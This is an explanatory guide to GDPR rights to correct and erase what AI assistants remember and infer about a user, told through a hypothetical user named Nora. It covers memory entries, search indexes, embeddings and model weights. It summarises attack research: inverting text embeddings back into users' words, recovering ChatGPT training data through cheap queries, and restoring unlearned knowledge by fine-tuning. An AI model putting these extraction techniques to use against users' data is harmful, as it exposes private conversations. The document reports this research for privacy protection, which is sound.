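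The law can accommodate this. California's regulations let a business keep a record of a deletion request to ensure that the data stay deleted. Under the GDPR, the provider would have to keep the record small and use it only to block the rejected claims. It should also let the filter, but not the model that answers Nora, read the record. Otherwise the list of rejected claims would become another profile.

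### Age prediction as a contrast

OpenAI has built a much clearer procedure for correcting ChatGPT's estimate of whether a user is under 18. ChatGPT bases this estimate on signals such as conversation topics, the times of day the person uses it and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age as a signal. If the system places an adult in ChatGPT for Teens, it restricts some content and features.

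If this happens to Nora, her account stays active and she receives an email and a prompt to verify her age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* as it stood in late November 2026. She can also select "Verify age" under Settings > Account > Age. Persona, an outside verification company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes what she submits within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions.

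After a user verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so the same signals can't produce the wrong guess again. It does nothing similar after Nora corrects "is planning to resign". OpenAI could accept her correction and stop inferring her career plans, and she wouldn't need a document to prove her intentions.

Age is unusually easy to correct because it has an objective answer and official proof. An inference like "fears failure" has neither, so no verification company could settle it. Nora must also give up some privacy by showing her face or an ID to correct a guess she never asked for. A selfie only yields another estimate, so an adult who looks young may need the ID.

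In August, Notebookcheck reported that age prediction had not yet reached the EU. OpenAI's page now includes separate verification rules for Italy, which suggests that the system operates in at least part of the EU. According to the page, verification is not available for every account, and the mobile apps may show the option to people who can't use it. Users can check whether their account is eligible by opening the verification page in a web browser. To object to the prediction itself, they can email OpenAI's privacy team.

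## Deleting a profile from text stores and search indexes

Nora may want "Fears failure" and everything else about her dispute at work deleted rather than corrected. Article 17 of the GDPR often gives her the right to have it deleted. She can delete some copies herself, but only the provider can access the rest.

### When a provider has to erase data

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a controller to erase personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies, so it helps to name the ground in the request. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) counts 205 violations that regulators penalised in the regulation's first five years, and attributes 41% of them to wrong decisions about whether a request was valid.

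Four of the grounds could apply to an assistant's memory:

| Ground | Where it fits Nora's profile | What the provider may answer |
|---|---|---|
| She withdraws consent | Gemini's Memory, for which Google relies on consent | It has another legal basis |
| The data are no longer needed | The chat about the late report, which she dealt with in spring | It still uses old chats to personalise answers |
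| She objects successfully | "Fears failure" | It has compelling grounds to keep the entry |
| The use was unlawful | "Has diabetes", if she never gave explicit consent | Her consent to memory covered it |

The other two grounds cover data that a law requires the controller to erase and data that an online service collected from a child. Nora can rely on several grounds at once. She can argue that the provider breaches its duty of accuracy by keeping "Is planning to resign" when it knows the statement is false, and that this breach makes the use unlawful.

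The right to erasure has five exceptions. A controller may keep data it needs for freedom of expression, for a legal obligation or public task under EU or national law, for public health, for archiving and research, or for legal claims. Each exception applies only as far as the processing is necessary. For example, a provider defending a lawsuit over one chat could keep that chat, but not the user's whole profile.

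The duty in Article 19 to inform recipients of the data covers erasure as well as correction. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* explains that the controller must name those recipients if the person asks. The CNIL recommends that developers who share datasets log the downloads, so that they know whom to tell.

Article 19 doesn't itself require the recipient to delete anything. It also probably doesn't cover a summary that Nora copied from ChatGPT into Gemini, because she disclosed it, not OpenAI. She would have to ask Google separately to delete it.

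### The order of deletion

Once Nora has saved her evidence, she should delete the sources first, so that the assistant can't recreate an entry she has just deleted.

| Step | What to delete | What survives if she skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | The chats about the email, the notice period and the training course; any uploaded copy of the email; the email itself, if the assistant can read her mailbox | The assistant can draw the same inferences again |
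| 2. Entries | "Is planning to resign", "Fears failure" and "Is avoiding long-term commitments at her current employer" | In ChatGPT's saved memories and in Claude, the entries outlive the chats |
| 3. Summaries | The line about preparing to leave her job | New chats may still start with the claim |
| 4. Search index | The passages from those chats and their embeddings | A search may bring back her question about notice |
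| 5. Caches | Temporary copies that make answers faster | The model may work from the old profile until the copy expires |
| 6. Connected apps | Drafts, notes or calendar entries that the assistant made there | The assistant may later read its own guess as a fact |
| 7. Other assistants | Any summary or chats she imported | The other provider's copy is unaffected |

Nora can do most of the deletion herself, but only the provider can clear the search index and the caches. She should start a new chat afterwards, because a chat already open may still contain the old profile.

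Some copies of a profile are easy to overlook. OpenAI lists archived chats and files in ChatGPT's Library among the places to check. In Claude, a user should also check each project's memory. Claude's memory entries remain when the chats they came from expire automatically, for example under an employer's schedule for deleting old chats.

Deleting a fact through the settings is safer than asking the assistant to forget it. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a user tells ChatGPT a fact and asks it to forget it, and the fact reappears in the next exchange. In another, a user removes a fact from Copilot's saved memories and is told that Copilot won't retain it, but Copilot later retrieves it from the chat history. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its replies in the same chat can still reveal what a deleted prompt said, so deleting the whole chat is safer.

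A request to forget something can create a new copy of it. If a user types "Forget that I'm planning to resign", the chat history will contain that sentence.

For the copies she can't reach, she could write:

> Under Article 17 GDPR, please erase the entry "Fears failure", which I have objected to, and the entry "Is planning to resign", which is false. Please also erase the chats they came from, every summary or later entry based on them, the matching passages and embeddings in your search index, and any cached copies. Under Article 19, please inform everyone who received this data and tell me who they are. If you keep anything, please tell me what, on what legal ground, and when the last backup copy will expire.

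### Why the embeddings have to go too

Embeddings are lists of numbers, but researchers have repeatedly turned them back into text. If a provider deletes the text of Nora's chats and keeps the embeddings, someone may still be able to recover some of what she wrote.

The earliest attacks recovered only a text's words, not their order, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In 2023, Morris and colleagues published a much stronger method called vec2text. One model generates a first guess at the text from its embedding. The program then computes the guess's embedding, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the wording. These steps repeat until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the original. In the best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly two dozen words) exactly.

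Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to newer commercial embedding models. They used 800 texts of each of five kinds, each 60 to 80 characters long, and counted a match if the wording was identical apart from capitalization and spacing.

| Embedding model | General requests recovered exactly | Health-related requests recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
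| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Nora's question about notice is 67 characters long, which is within the tested range. Even when the wording differed, the recovered requests were usually close in meaning to the originals. Health questions may have been easier to recover because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of". Short pieces of code were the hardest to recover. The 2023 test used other texts and settings, so the lower figures don't show that newer embeddings are safer.

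Elaasar and Lopes trained the attack on about 8.8 million web passages, which took around 61 hours on five graphics processors for OpenAI's model. Newer methods take less effort. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker only needs to query the embedding model to see which one fits best.

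Attackers don't need the exact wording of a text to learn something about a person. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) inverted the embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies and recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places. The same attack recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which differ greatly from its training text, and did badly on OpenAI's embeddings, which it wasn't built for. An attacker therefore needs a tool suited to the embedding model and the type of text, but short everyday questions are among the easier targets.

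### How a search index deletes

Many vector databases use an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each embedding to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one embedding, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, and stops when no neighbour is closer.

Removing an embedding outright would break some of these routes, so the database usually marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results. Its numbers remain stored until the operator rebuilds the index or, as *Curator* (2024) describes, a new embedding takes the old one's slot.

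Chakraborttii and colleagues used 5,000 Wikipedia records to test whether deleting records also removes them from disk. In ChromaDB, a popular open-source database, they deleted 500 records with the normal command. Searches no longer returned them, but the files stayed the same size, and the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from the disk, virtually unchanged. The type of index they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function. They couldn't read the files of a third system, Weaviate, but its storage grew from 52.5 MB to 55.4 MB after the deletion, which suggests that the data stayed.

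Rebuilding the index removes deleted embeddings from the current file but not from earlier copies. One remedy is to encrypt each user's embeddings with a separate key and destroy the key on deletion. In a test of this method, the attack recovered nothing, and encrypting 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds. The method fails if the key survives, which can happen because some databases also leave deleted rows on disk until they reuse the space.

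These experiments assume that the attacker can read the provider's disks. A leftover embedding won't make the assistant mention Nora's resignation, but it could reveal it to an intruder or a dishonest employee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how often they clean their indexes, so outsiders can't tell how long leftover embeddings last.

The GDPR does not specify how thoroughly a company must delete data. Sun and colleagues point out that a company could erase data from the hardware itself or merely stop its service from using them. They also note that immediate deletion slowed two common databases by up to 20%. Chakraborttii and colleagues read the EU regulators' guidelines as requiring irreversible erasure. Hiding a record from search results would not meet that requirement. I find their reading convincing for data that someone can still copy from the disk and read.

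### Deleting what the system derived

Erasing the original message often leaves copies of its content in place. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random codes in old conversations, let a memory system summarise them, and then tried to delete the codes. When they removed only the original text, they could still extract about 20% of the codes from the summaries, the same share as with no deletion. Three methods reduced this to zero: rewriting the summary from the cleaned conversation, deleting the summary, or blacking out the code in every copy. The deletion test covered only 50 cases, and a random code is easier to find than a trait such as "fears failure", which a summary can reword in many ways.

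*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* tested a prototype that finds reworded copies by recording which messages were in the model's context whenever it wrote something. Before deletion, the system answered every question about the facts that 100 invented people wanted removed. Afterwards, it answered 2.5%. The same models without such records still answered at least 96% when only told to remove the facts.

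The prototype also did better than deleting every message that resembled the unwanted fact. In a smaller test, deleting the results of a fairly broad similarity search still left 9% of the questions answerable and reduced accuracy on unrelated facts from 100% to 86%. Broadening the search enough to match the prototype's deletion rate reduced that accuracy to about 26%.

*Forget the Lineage* uses encryption to make deletion permanent. The key to each memory depends on the keys of everything in the model's input when it wrote that memory, so destroying the key to one message also makes every summary and entry based on it unreadable, without the system having to find them. The researchers planted 71 secrets in long conversations, deleted them, and then tried to recover them as an attacker who had stolen every file and the current keys. They recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion and 67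 when each item had its own independent key, because the summaries survived. With linked keys they recovered none.

The drawback is that this also destroys memories that merely drew on the deleted message. If a memory draws on f messages and the user deletes each message with probability p, the chance that the memory survives is

(1 − p)^f

If a user deletes 1% of all messages, a memory based on 4 messages has a 0.99⁴, or about 96%, chance of surviving, and a memory based on 100 messages has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance. The measurements fit this well. Deleting 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of the memories when the model wrote them from four messages at a time, but 73% when it wrote them from whole sessions plus earlier summaries. Rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages largely restored answer quality.

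A provider that condenses months of chats into one description would therefore have to rewrite much of it after almost any deletion. This is a reason to work from short passages instead, which also produced better answers in these tests.

Current memory systems are far from this standard. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, gave six systems 135 requests to forget something, including conclusions the user had never stated. A system passed a request only if it forgot the fact, resisted attempts to extract it, kept unrelated facts and could still learn similar ones. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, whichever of the three language models it used.

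That test is strict, because one wrong answer means the whole request counts as failed. But even when the researchers just asked for the deleted fact, the systems withheld it in only 7% to 41% of cases. Most had no way to act on a deletion request, and some stored it as another message. The conversations were artificial, and the test didn't include the commercial assistants, which have a delete button.

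Many research systems let old memories fade instead of deleting them, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents. A faded memory ranks lower in searches, but some queries can still retrieve it, so fading doesn't satisfy an erasure request.

### When the remaining chats still give it away

Deleting a statement and all its copies may not remove the information it contained. Suppose another user really is planning to resign, tells the assistant, and later deletes that message and everything made from it. Her questions about notice periods, references and moving a pension remain, and together they reveal her plan.

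*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 456 invented secrets in conversations that ran for one to three months. About eight ordinary messages hinted at each secret. No single message was enough to reveal it, but on average about 16 different combinations of messages were.

After the researchers deleted the message that stated the secret, the assistants answered fewer questions about it. With a simple store of past messages, the success rate fell from above 90% to below 60%. But when the researchers gave the same language model all the remaining hints, it worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets. After they deleted ten more messages chosen by a language model, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable, although deleting the right three messages would have been enough on average.

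The researchers designed the hints to be sufficient and gave them to the model together, so these are estimates of what a determined person could find out. An ordinary chat would reveal less. Still, deleting one chat at a time is a poor way to remove a subject. A user who wants to remove a whole subject is better off searching the history for everything related to it, or deleting every chat from the period, even though some useful chats will be lost.

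### What may lawfully remain

Companies usually delete logs on a schedule. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Backups are harder to clear because a company can't easily remove one person's data from a copy of an entire system. In 2025, 32 European regulators questioned 764 organisations about erasure, and deletion from backups was among the recurring difficulties (EDPB, 2026). Sun and colleagues note that Google Cloud guarantees to erase all copies within 180 days.

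The UK regulator accepts that deleted data may stay in a backup until the normal schedule overwrites it, provided the organisation doesn't use it for anything else in the meantime. The provider also needs a list of recent deletions to reapply whenever it restores a backup. Without one, restoring a backup after a technical failure could bring back Nora's old profile months after she deleted it.

A chat that human reviewers have already seen may stay for much longer, up to three years at Google. Safety records can also outlast the chat. Anthropic keeps even incognito chats on work accounts for at least 30 days for safety reasons. A provider has a good case for keeping a chat that contains a serious threat, at least for a limited time, but it would find it much harder to justify keeping a profile entry such as "Fears failure" in a safety file. Nora can ask the provider to keep only the record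 needed for safety and to stop using it for personalisation.

A court can also order a provider to stop deleting chats. In *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The news organisations had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats, which would destroy evidence. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use through the developer interface, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June.

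For more than four months, a chat that a user deleted disappeared from the screen, but the user could not get OpenAI to erase the preserved copy. The parties then agreed to end the arrangement, and in October the court released OpenAI from the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but it still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, as well as new logs from accounts that the news organisations had flagged.

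If a US order like this covered Nora's chats, the GDPR's exceptions to the right to erasure might not justify keeping all of them. The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under the law of the EU or its member states, so a US order doesn't qualify. OpenAI could rely on the exception for legal claims, since it was a party to the lawsuit, but it would have to show that keeping her chats was necessary for the case. That is plausible for a chat that reproduces a newspaper article, but much less plausible for a question about notice periods.

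## Removing what has been trained into model weights

Nora can delete her chats, but that doesn't change a model already trained on them. If her training setting was on, her email about the late report could have reached a model's weights months before she first looked at her profile. Her chances of getting it removed depend on how the provider trained the model, and regulators have disagreed about whether the law gives her any claim against the model.

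### Why there is no record to delete

Training adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of text. If θ stands for all the weights, x for a piece of text and L for the model's error in predicting it, one step is

θ_new = θ_old − η × ∇L(θ_old; x)

where ∇L, the gradient, shows how the error would change if each weight changed, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. CNIL calls the contribution of each piece of data "diffuse" and notes that researchers are still working on ways to trace it.

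A provider cannot remove the effect of Nora's example by logging its training step and subtracting that step later, because in a real model the example also changes every step that follows. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards the number in the next example. Nora's example is 4, so the weight moves to 2. The next user's example is 2, so the weight stays at 2. Subtracting Nora's step of 2 would leave the weight at 0, but if the model had never trained on her example, the next user's example would have moved the weight from 0 to 1.

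Models memorise some text word for word. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that if a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Nora pasted her email once, so a model probably can't reproduce it word for word.

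A model can also learn something that no training example states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and one city that appeared only under a code name. The model could then identify the city as Paris, though the effect was unreliable, especially in smaller models. A model trained on fifty of Nora's chats could in principle connect her name with a dispute that no single chat describes in full, and the provider could not find the dispute by searching for a sentence that states it.

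### Shared models, personal adapters and distilled models

Most large providers may train their shared models on users' chats, but none describes a way for a user to find out whether a particular chat was used to train a particular model.

If a provider trained extra weights for each user, they would probably take the form of an adapter. The most common kind, called LoRA, leaves a large matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

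W' = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. If a provider trained B and A only on Nora's chats, deleting both matrices would restore the original model exactly, as long as nobody had merged them into W. Any backups of the two matrices would also have to be deleted.

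An adapter like this would also be easier to challenge legally. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which deals with AI models, concludes that a model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic their voice, for example, can't be anonymous. An adapter that imitated Nora's writing would be a close parallel. Companies do fine-tune models on their own files, and if Nora's employer did this with staff chats, she should send her request to the employer.

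A third possibility is distillation, in which the developer trains a new model, the student, to match the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Google announced in 2024 that it trained Gemini 1.5 Flash this way from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published distilled versions of its R1 model in January 2025. The student may never process Nora's chat, but if the teacher reproduces part of her email while generating training text, the student learns from that copy. Retraining the teacher afterwards doesn't change the student.

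| Kind of model | Known use | What would remove Nora's data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model trained on many users' chats | Yes, by most of the large providers | Retraining without her chats; unlearning may reduce their effect |
| Adapter trained for one user | Not announced for any large consumer assistant | Deleting the adapter and its backups |
| Model distilled from another | Yes, though developers rarely disclose whether the teacher learned from users' chats | Distilling again from a cleaned teacher |

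### Retraining all or part of the model

The surest method is to remove Nora's chats from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This is very expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the final training run of GPT-4, a 2023 model, cost about $40 million, and the largest models since then have cost more.

The provider may not have to retrain the model from scratch, however. Developers usually train a model on a large collection of general text and then fine-tune it on smaller, selected datasets. If users' chats enter only during fine-tuning, the provider can return to the copy it saved before that stage and repeat the fine-tuning without the deleted chats. Keeping chats out of the first stage therefore means that later deletions require much less retraining.

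A provider can also collect requests and handle them together by retraining periodically. CNIL accepts this, and the provider may use the GDPR's two-month extension to do it. Large providers replace their models often, so taking Nora's chats out of the dataset may be enough to keep them out of the next model. But that only works if the next model doesn't start from the old weights. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a developer keeps updating one model, each version depends on the earlier versions and therefore on all the data used to train them.

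In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which gives the same guarantee with less computation. It splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. When a user deletes a chat, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

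With 100 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on 1% of the data. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 100 deletions fall on shards at random, the chance that a given shard escapes all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the provider has to retrain about

100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 63

of the 100 models. A single user can have a similar effect. If the provider had scattered 50 of Nora's chats at random, her request alone would touch about 40 shards. Keeping each user's chats together in one shard avoids this.

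Slicing reduces the retraining a little more. Within a shard, the provider adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice, so after a deletion it can restart from the copy made before the affected slice. Suppose there are ten slices, and each stage trains on all the slices added so far. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of computation, or 55 in total. A deletion from the last slice repeats only the final stage, which takes 10 units, while a deletion from the first repeats all 55. Averaged over the ten slices, a deletion repeats 38.5 units, or 70% of the total.

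In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests, SISA made deletion 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. SISA is a poor fit for large language models, because each of the 100 models would learn from only 1% of the text, and the provider would have to run all of them for every answer. Sharding only the fine-tuning data is more realistic. S3T, a method Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2024, trains separate adapter layers on separate slices of data, and the developer switches off the layers that a deletion affects. None of the main assistant providers has announced that it uses SISA or S3T.

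Providers can also limit in advance how much any one text can influence the weights. Differential privacy does this by capping the effect of each example and adding random noise during training. Google released a model trained this way, VaultGemma, in September 2025. For any possible result of training, the method guarantees

P(result with the text) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

with ε at most 2 and δ close to zero. Since e² is about 7.4, the presence of one text can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely. The guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole users, so it is much weaker for someone with hundreds of chats. Google estimated that VaultGemma was about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier, which is a high price for a commercial assistant.

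### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and trains it a little further, so that it behaves roughly as if it had never processed the unwanted text. The developer needs a forget set F, such as Nora's chats, and a retain set R of other text on which the model should keep performing well. The simplest version runs training backwards on F by minimising

−L(θ; F) + λ × L(θ; R)

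Because of the minus sign, the model's score improves as it gets worse at predicting Nora's chats. The second term penalises it for getting worse at everything else, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The error on F has no upper limit, however, so training can keep raising it until the model produces nonsense.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed a gentler objective in 2024, called negative preference optimisation. It minimises the average over F of

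(2/β) × log(1 + (p / p₀)^β)

where p is the probability the model now gives to an unwanted text, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting. As p approaches zero, the expression approaches zero too and can't go any lower. The size of each push on the weights is multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is p/p₀. With β set to 1, this factor is 1 at the start and falls to 0.18 once the model gives the text a tenth of its original probability. The pushing therefore fades as the model forgets.

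Both methods need the text that the model is supposed to forget. If the provider has already deleted Nora's chats everywhere else, the copy she saved as evidence may be the only one left. If she wants to ask for unlearning, she should do so in her erasure request and offer to supply the text.

### How well unlearning works

TOFU, one of the first widely used benchmarks, appeared in 2024 and consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, try to make it forget some, and compare it with a model that never learned about those authors. None of the methods in the original paper came close to that model. Negative preference optimisation later achieved reasonable results on TOFU even when the model had to forget half the authors, while older methods struggled with a tenth.

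MUSE, from the same year, tested eight methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of them reduced the model's ability to reproduce the texts or answer questions about them. But with all except one, an outsider could still find strong signs that the texts had been in the training data. The models also got worse as deletion requests accumulated, which is a serious problem for a provider that receives requests every day.

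Other experiments in 2024 showed that models often regained unlearned knowledge after further training. Łucki and colleagues took models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and recovered most of it by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had unlearned, then tested them on the others. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on those other facts, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

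Compression can have the same effect. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.3 and erases the change. In 2024 Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. The models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight. Nora can't fine-tune or compress ChatGPT, but OpenAI can, and a provider might bring back forgotten text without noticing.

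Results improved in 2025. Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, partly scrambled a copy of the weights with noise, and then trained that copy to match the suppressed model's outputs. The copy regained the model's other abilities but not the suppressed knowledge. In tests on small models, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% as much computation. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues described a way to steer chosen knowledge into a separate group of weights during training, so that the developer can delete that group afterwards. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a leading unlearning method.

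Both results concern broad subjects, such as biology or a type of arithmetic. A person's chats are harder to remove because they are few and overlap with everything else the model knows about emails and managers. Steering also requires the developer to label the material before training, but Nora decided to object only afterwards. Even at 60–80% of the cost, a provider would need many requests to justify repeating such a process for a large model.

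Unlearning can also harm other people or the person who asked for it. Grasshoff and colleagues note that it can reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others, and that someone who can query the model before and after unlearning may be able to reconstruct the deleted data from the difference. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, Pesch (2025) adds that removing one person's data can make the remaining data easier to extract.

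### Whether any test covers inferences

The main benchmarks test whether a model has forgotten facts stated in its training text. In TOFU, for example, the model must forget an invented author's birthplace. Inferences about a user can also appear in training text. OpenAI may train on remembered information, so the entry "Is planning to resign" could become training text, and an unlearning method would treat it like any other sentence.

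The benchmarks don't cover facts that a model infers. Wu and colleagues came closest in 2024 with a test they called deep unlearning. A model trained on the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father can infer that Ann is Carl's grandmother, so removing that third fact also requires removing at least one of the first two. The methods they tried either left the fact deducible or removed many unrelated facts.

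Unlike family relationships, "fears failure" doesn't follow strict rules. The model learned from millions of texts how anxious people write, so it can make the same guess about anyone who pastes in a similar email. A model retrained without any of Nora's writing would still make that guess from her email. For an inference like this, the provider gains little by changing the weights and much more by deleting the stored email and entry.

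### Whether a model contains personal data

The rights to access, correction and erasure apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a trained model always counts as anonymous, and in December 2024 the EDPB answered that it doesn't. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone, by means they are reasonably likely to use, could extract data about people in the training set or obtain such data through queries. Data that the model inferred can count as personal even if they are inaccurate. Regulators may expect more from a model open to the public than from one that only a company's own staff can use.

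The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for consultation in July 2026, explain the general test in more detail. They treat data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. If any of these is possible, the organisation must look further. The 2024 opinion notes that models usually contain no separate records to isolate or link, so whether information can be inferred will probably decide most cases. The answer can also differ between organisations, since a provider that still has Nora's chats might recognise her in an output where a stranger would not.

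HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data-protection authority, had taken the opposite view five months before the EDPB's opinion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. Before training, software cuts text into fragments, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns only which fragments tend to follow which. Unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number, a fragment such as "ller" isn't meant to identify a particular person or thing.

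The authority also discounted extraction attacks, arguing that they take expertise, may be illegal in Germany, and require the training data to confirm that an output is real. It said the $200 figure for the attack on ChatGPT covered only the queries. On this view, users could demand correction or deletion of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model.

The argument about fragments would also apply to a text file, which consists of letters that mean nothing on their own but still contains personal data because a program can put them back in order. The important question is whether someone can recover the information, which is how the EDPB approaches it. Pesch argues that this is almost certainly possible for some people in public models, because researchers keep trying and succeeding, and a simple prompt beginning "Who is" can be enough.

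The law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position, arguing that a model contains only the few personal data it memorised because they appeared often in the training data. The prompt is the key to those data, and whether anyone is likely to use it depends on the application. This view fits the evidence on repetition quite well. It would give many well-known people rights over the model, but most private users, like Nora, would have none.

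The Hamburg authority seems to have changed its view since then. In May 2025, as Meta began training on its European users' data, HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warned that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into models and that a later objection can't reverse this. Pesch, citing two independent sources, reports that the authority expressly gave up its 2024 view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's plans. This account is second-hand, but a provider that cites the 2024 paper against Nora today would be relying on weak authority.

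CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) follows the EDPB and offers developers a method for testing their models. The tools for such tests are still immature. When the CNIL launched *PANAME*, a project to build a shared tool, it noted that no unified framework existed.

### Whether a user can demand retraining

Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argued in 2023 that the right to erasure must include full retraining, because no other method has a proven guarantee of removing the data. The wording of Article 17 of the GDPR supports them, since cost is not among its listed exceptions. The article mentions cost only in the duty to tell other controllers about an erasure request for data the controller has made public.

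According to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, whether a developer must grant a request to remove someone's data from a model depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm their disclosure could do, and how far compliance would interfere with the developer's freedom to run a business. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase her from a large language model that properly informs people about her role. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle find a solution. The CNIL adds that if techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

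The CNIL's position has also become more favourable to developers. In its earlier guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), the CNIL told them to consider retraining whenever this wasn't disproportionate, and it didn't mention filtering a model's outputs as a substitute.

The CNIL justifies weighing the two sides by treating erasure as mostly a consequence of the right to object, which does involve a balance. This reasoning is less convincing for the other grounds for erasure. Article 17 provides for no similar balancing when Nora withdraws her consent, or when the provider never had a legal basis for training on her chats. In those cases, the provider would have to rely on the general principle that data protection must respect other fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business.

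Regulators have more power than users here. Under the EDPB's opinion, they can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to retrain it, erase part or all of the dataset or, if proportionate, erase the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos.

Full retraining for Nora alone seems disproportionate to me, since her email is probably not recoverable from the weights. Her claim to be left out of the next training run is much stronger, because it costs the provider little. The EDPB recommends, as extra safeguards, waiting for a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, and letting people report outputs that repeat their data so that the developer can consider unlearning. She could write:

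> Please tell me whether you used any of my chats or the information you remember about me to train a model, and if so, which models. Please remove this data from every training dataset and keep it out of future training, including further training of existing models. If you will not retrain a current model or apply unlearning to it, please explain why and how you prevent it from revealing my data.

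A provider may answer that it can't identify Nora in the weights. Article 11 of the GDPR allows for that and doesn't require controllers to collect extra data merely to identify someone. Grasshoff and colleagues accept that this may be reasonable but warn that it could become a dangerous loophole if regulators interpret it broadly. Nora can make that answer harder to rely on by quoting the sentences she is worried about.

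### Filters as a substitute

When retraining is disproportionate, CNIL accepts a filter that checks the system's outputs and blocks or alters personal data, provided the developer shows that it is effective and hard to get around. Developers can also use a filter until the next retraining. Pesch thinks removing data from a model is usually laborious rather than impossible, but agrees that filters may be enough in individual cases.

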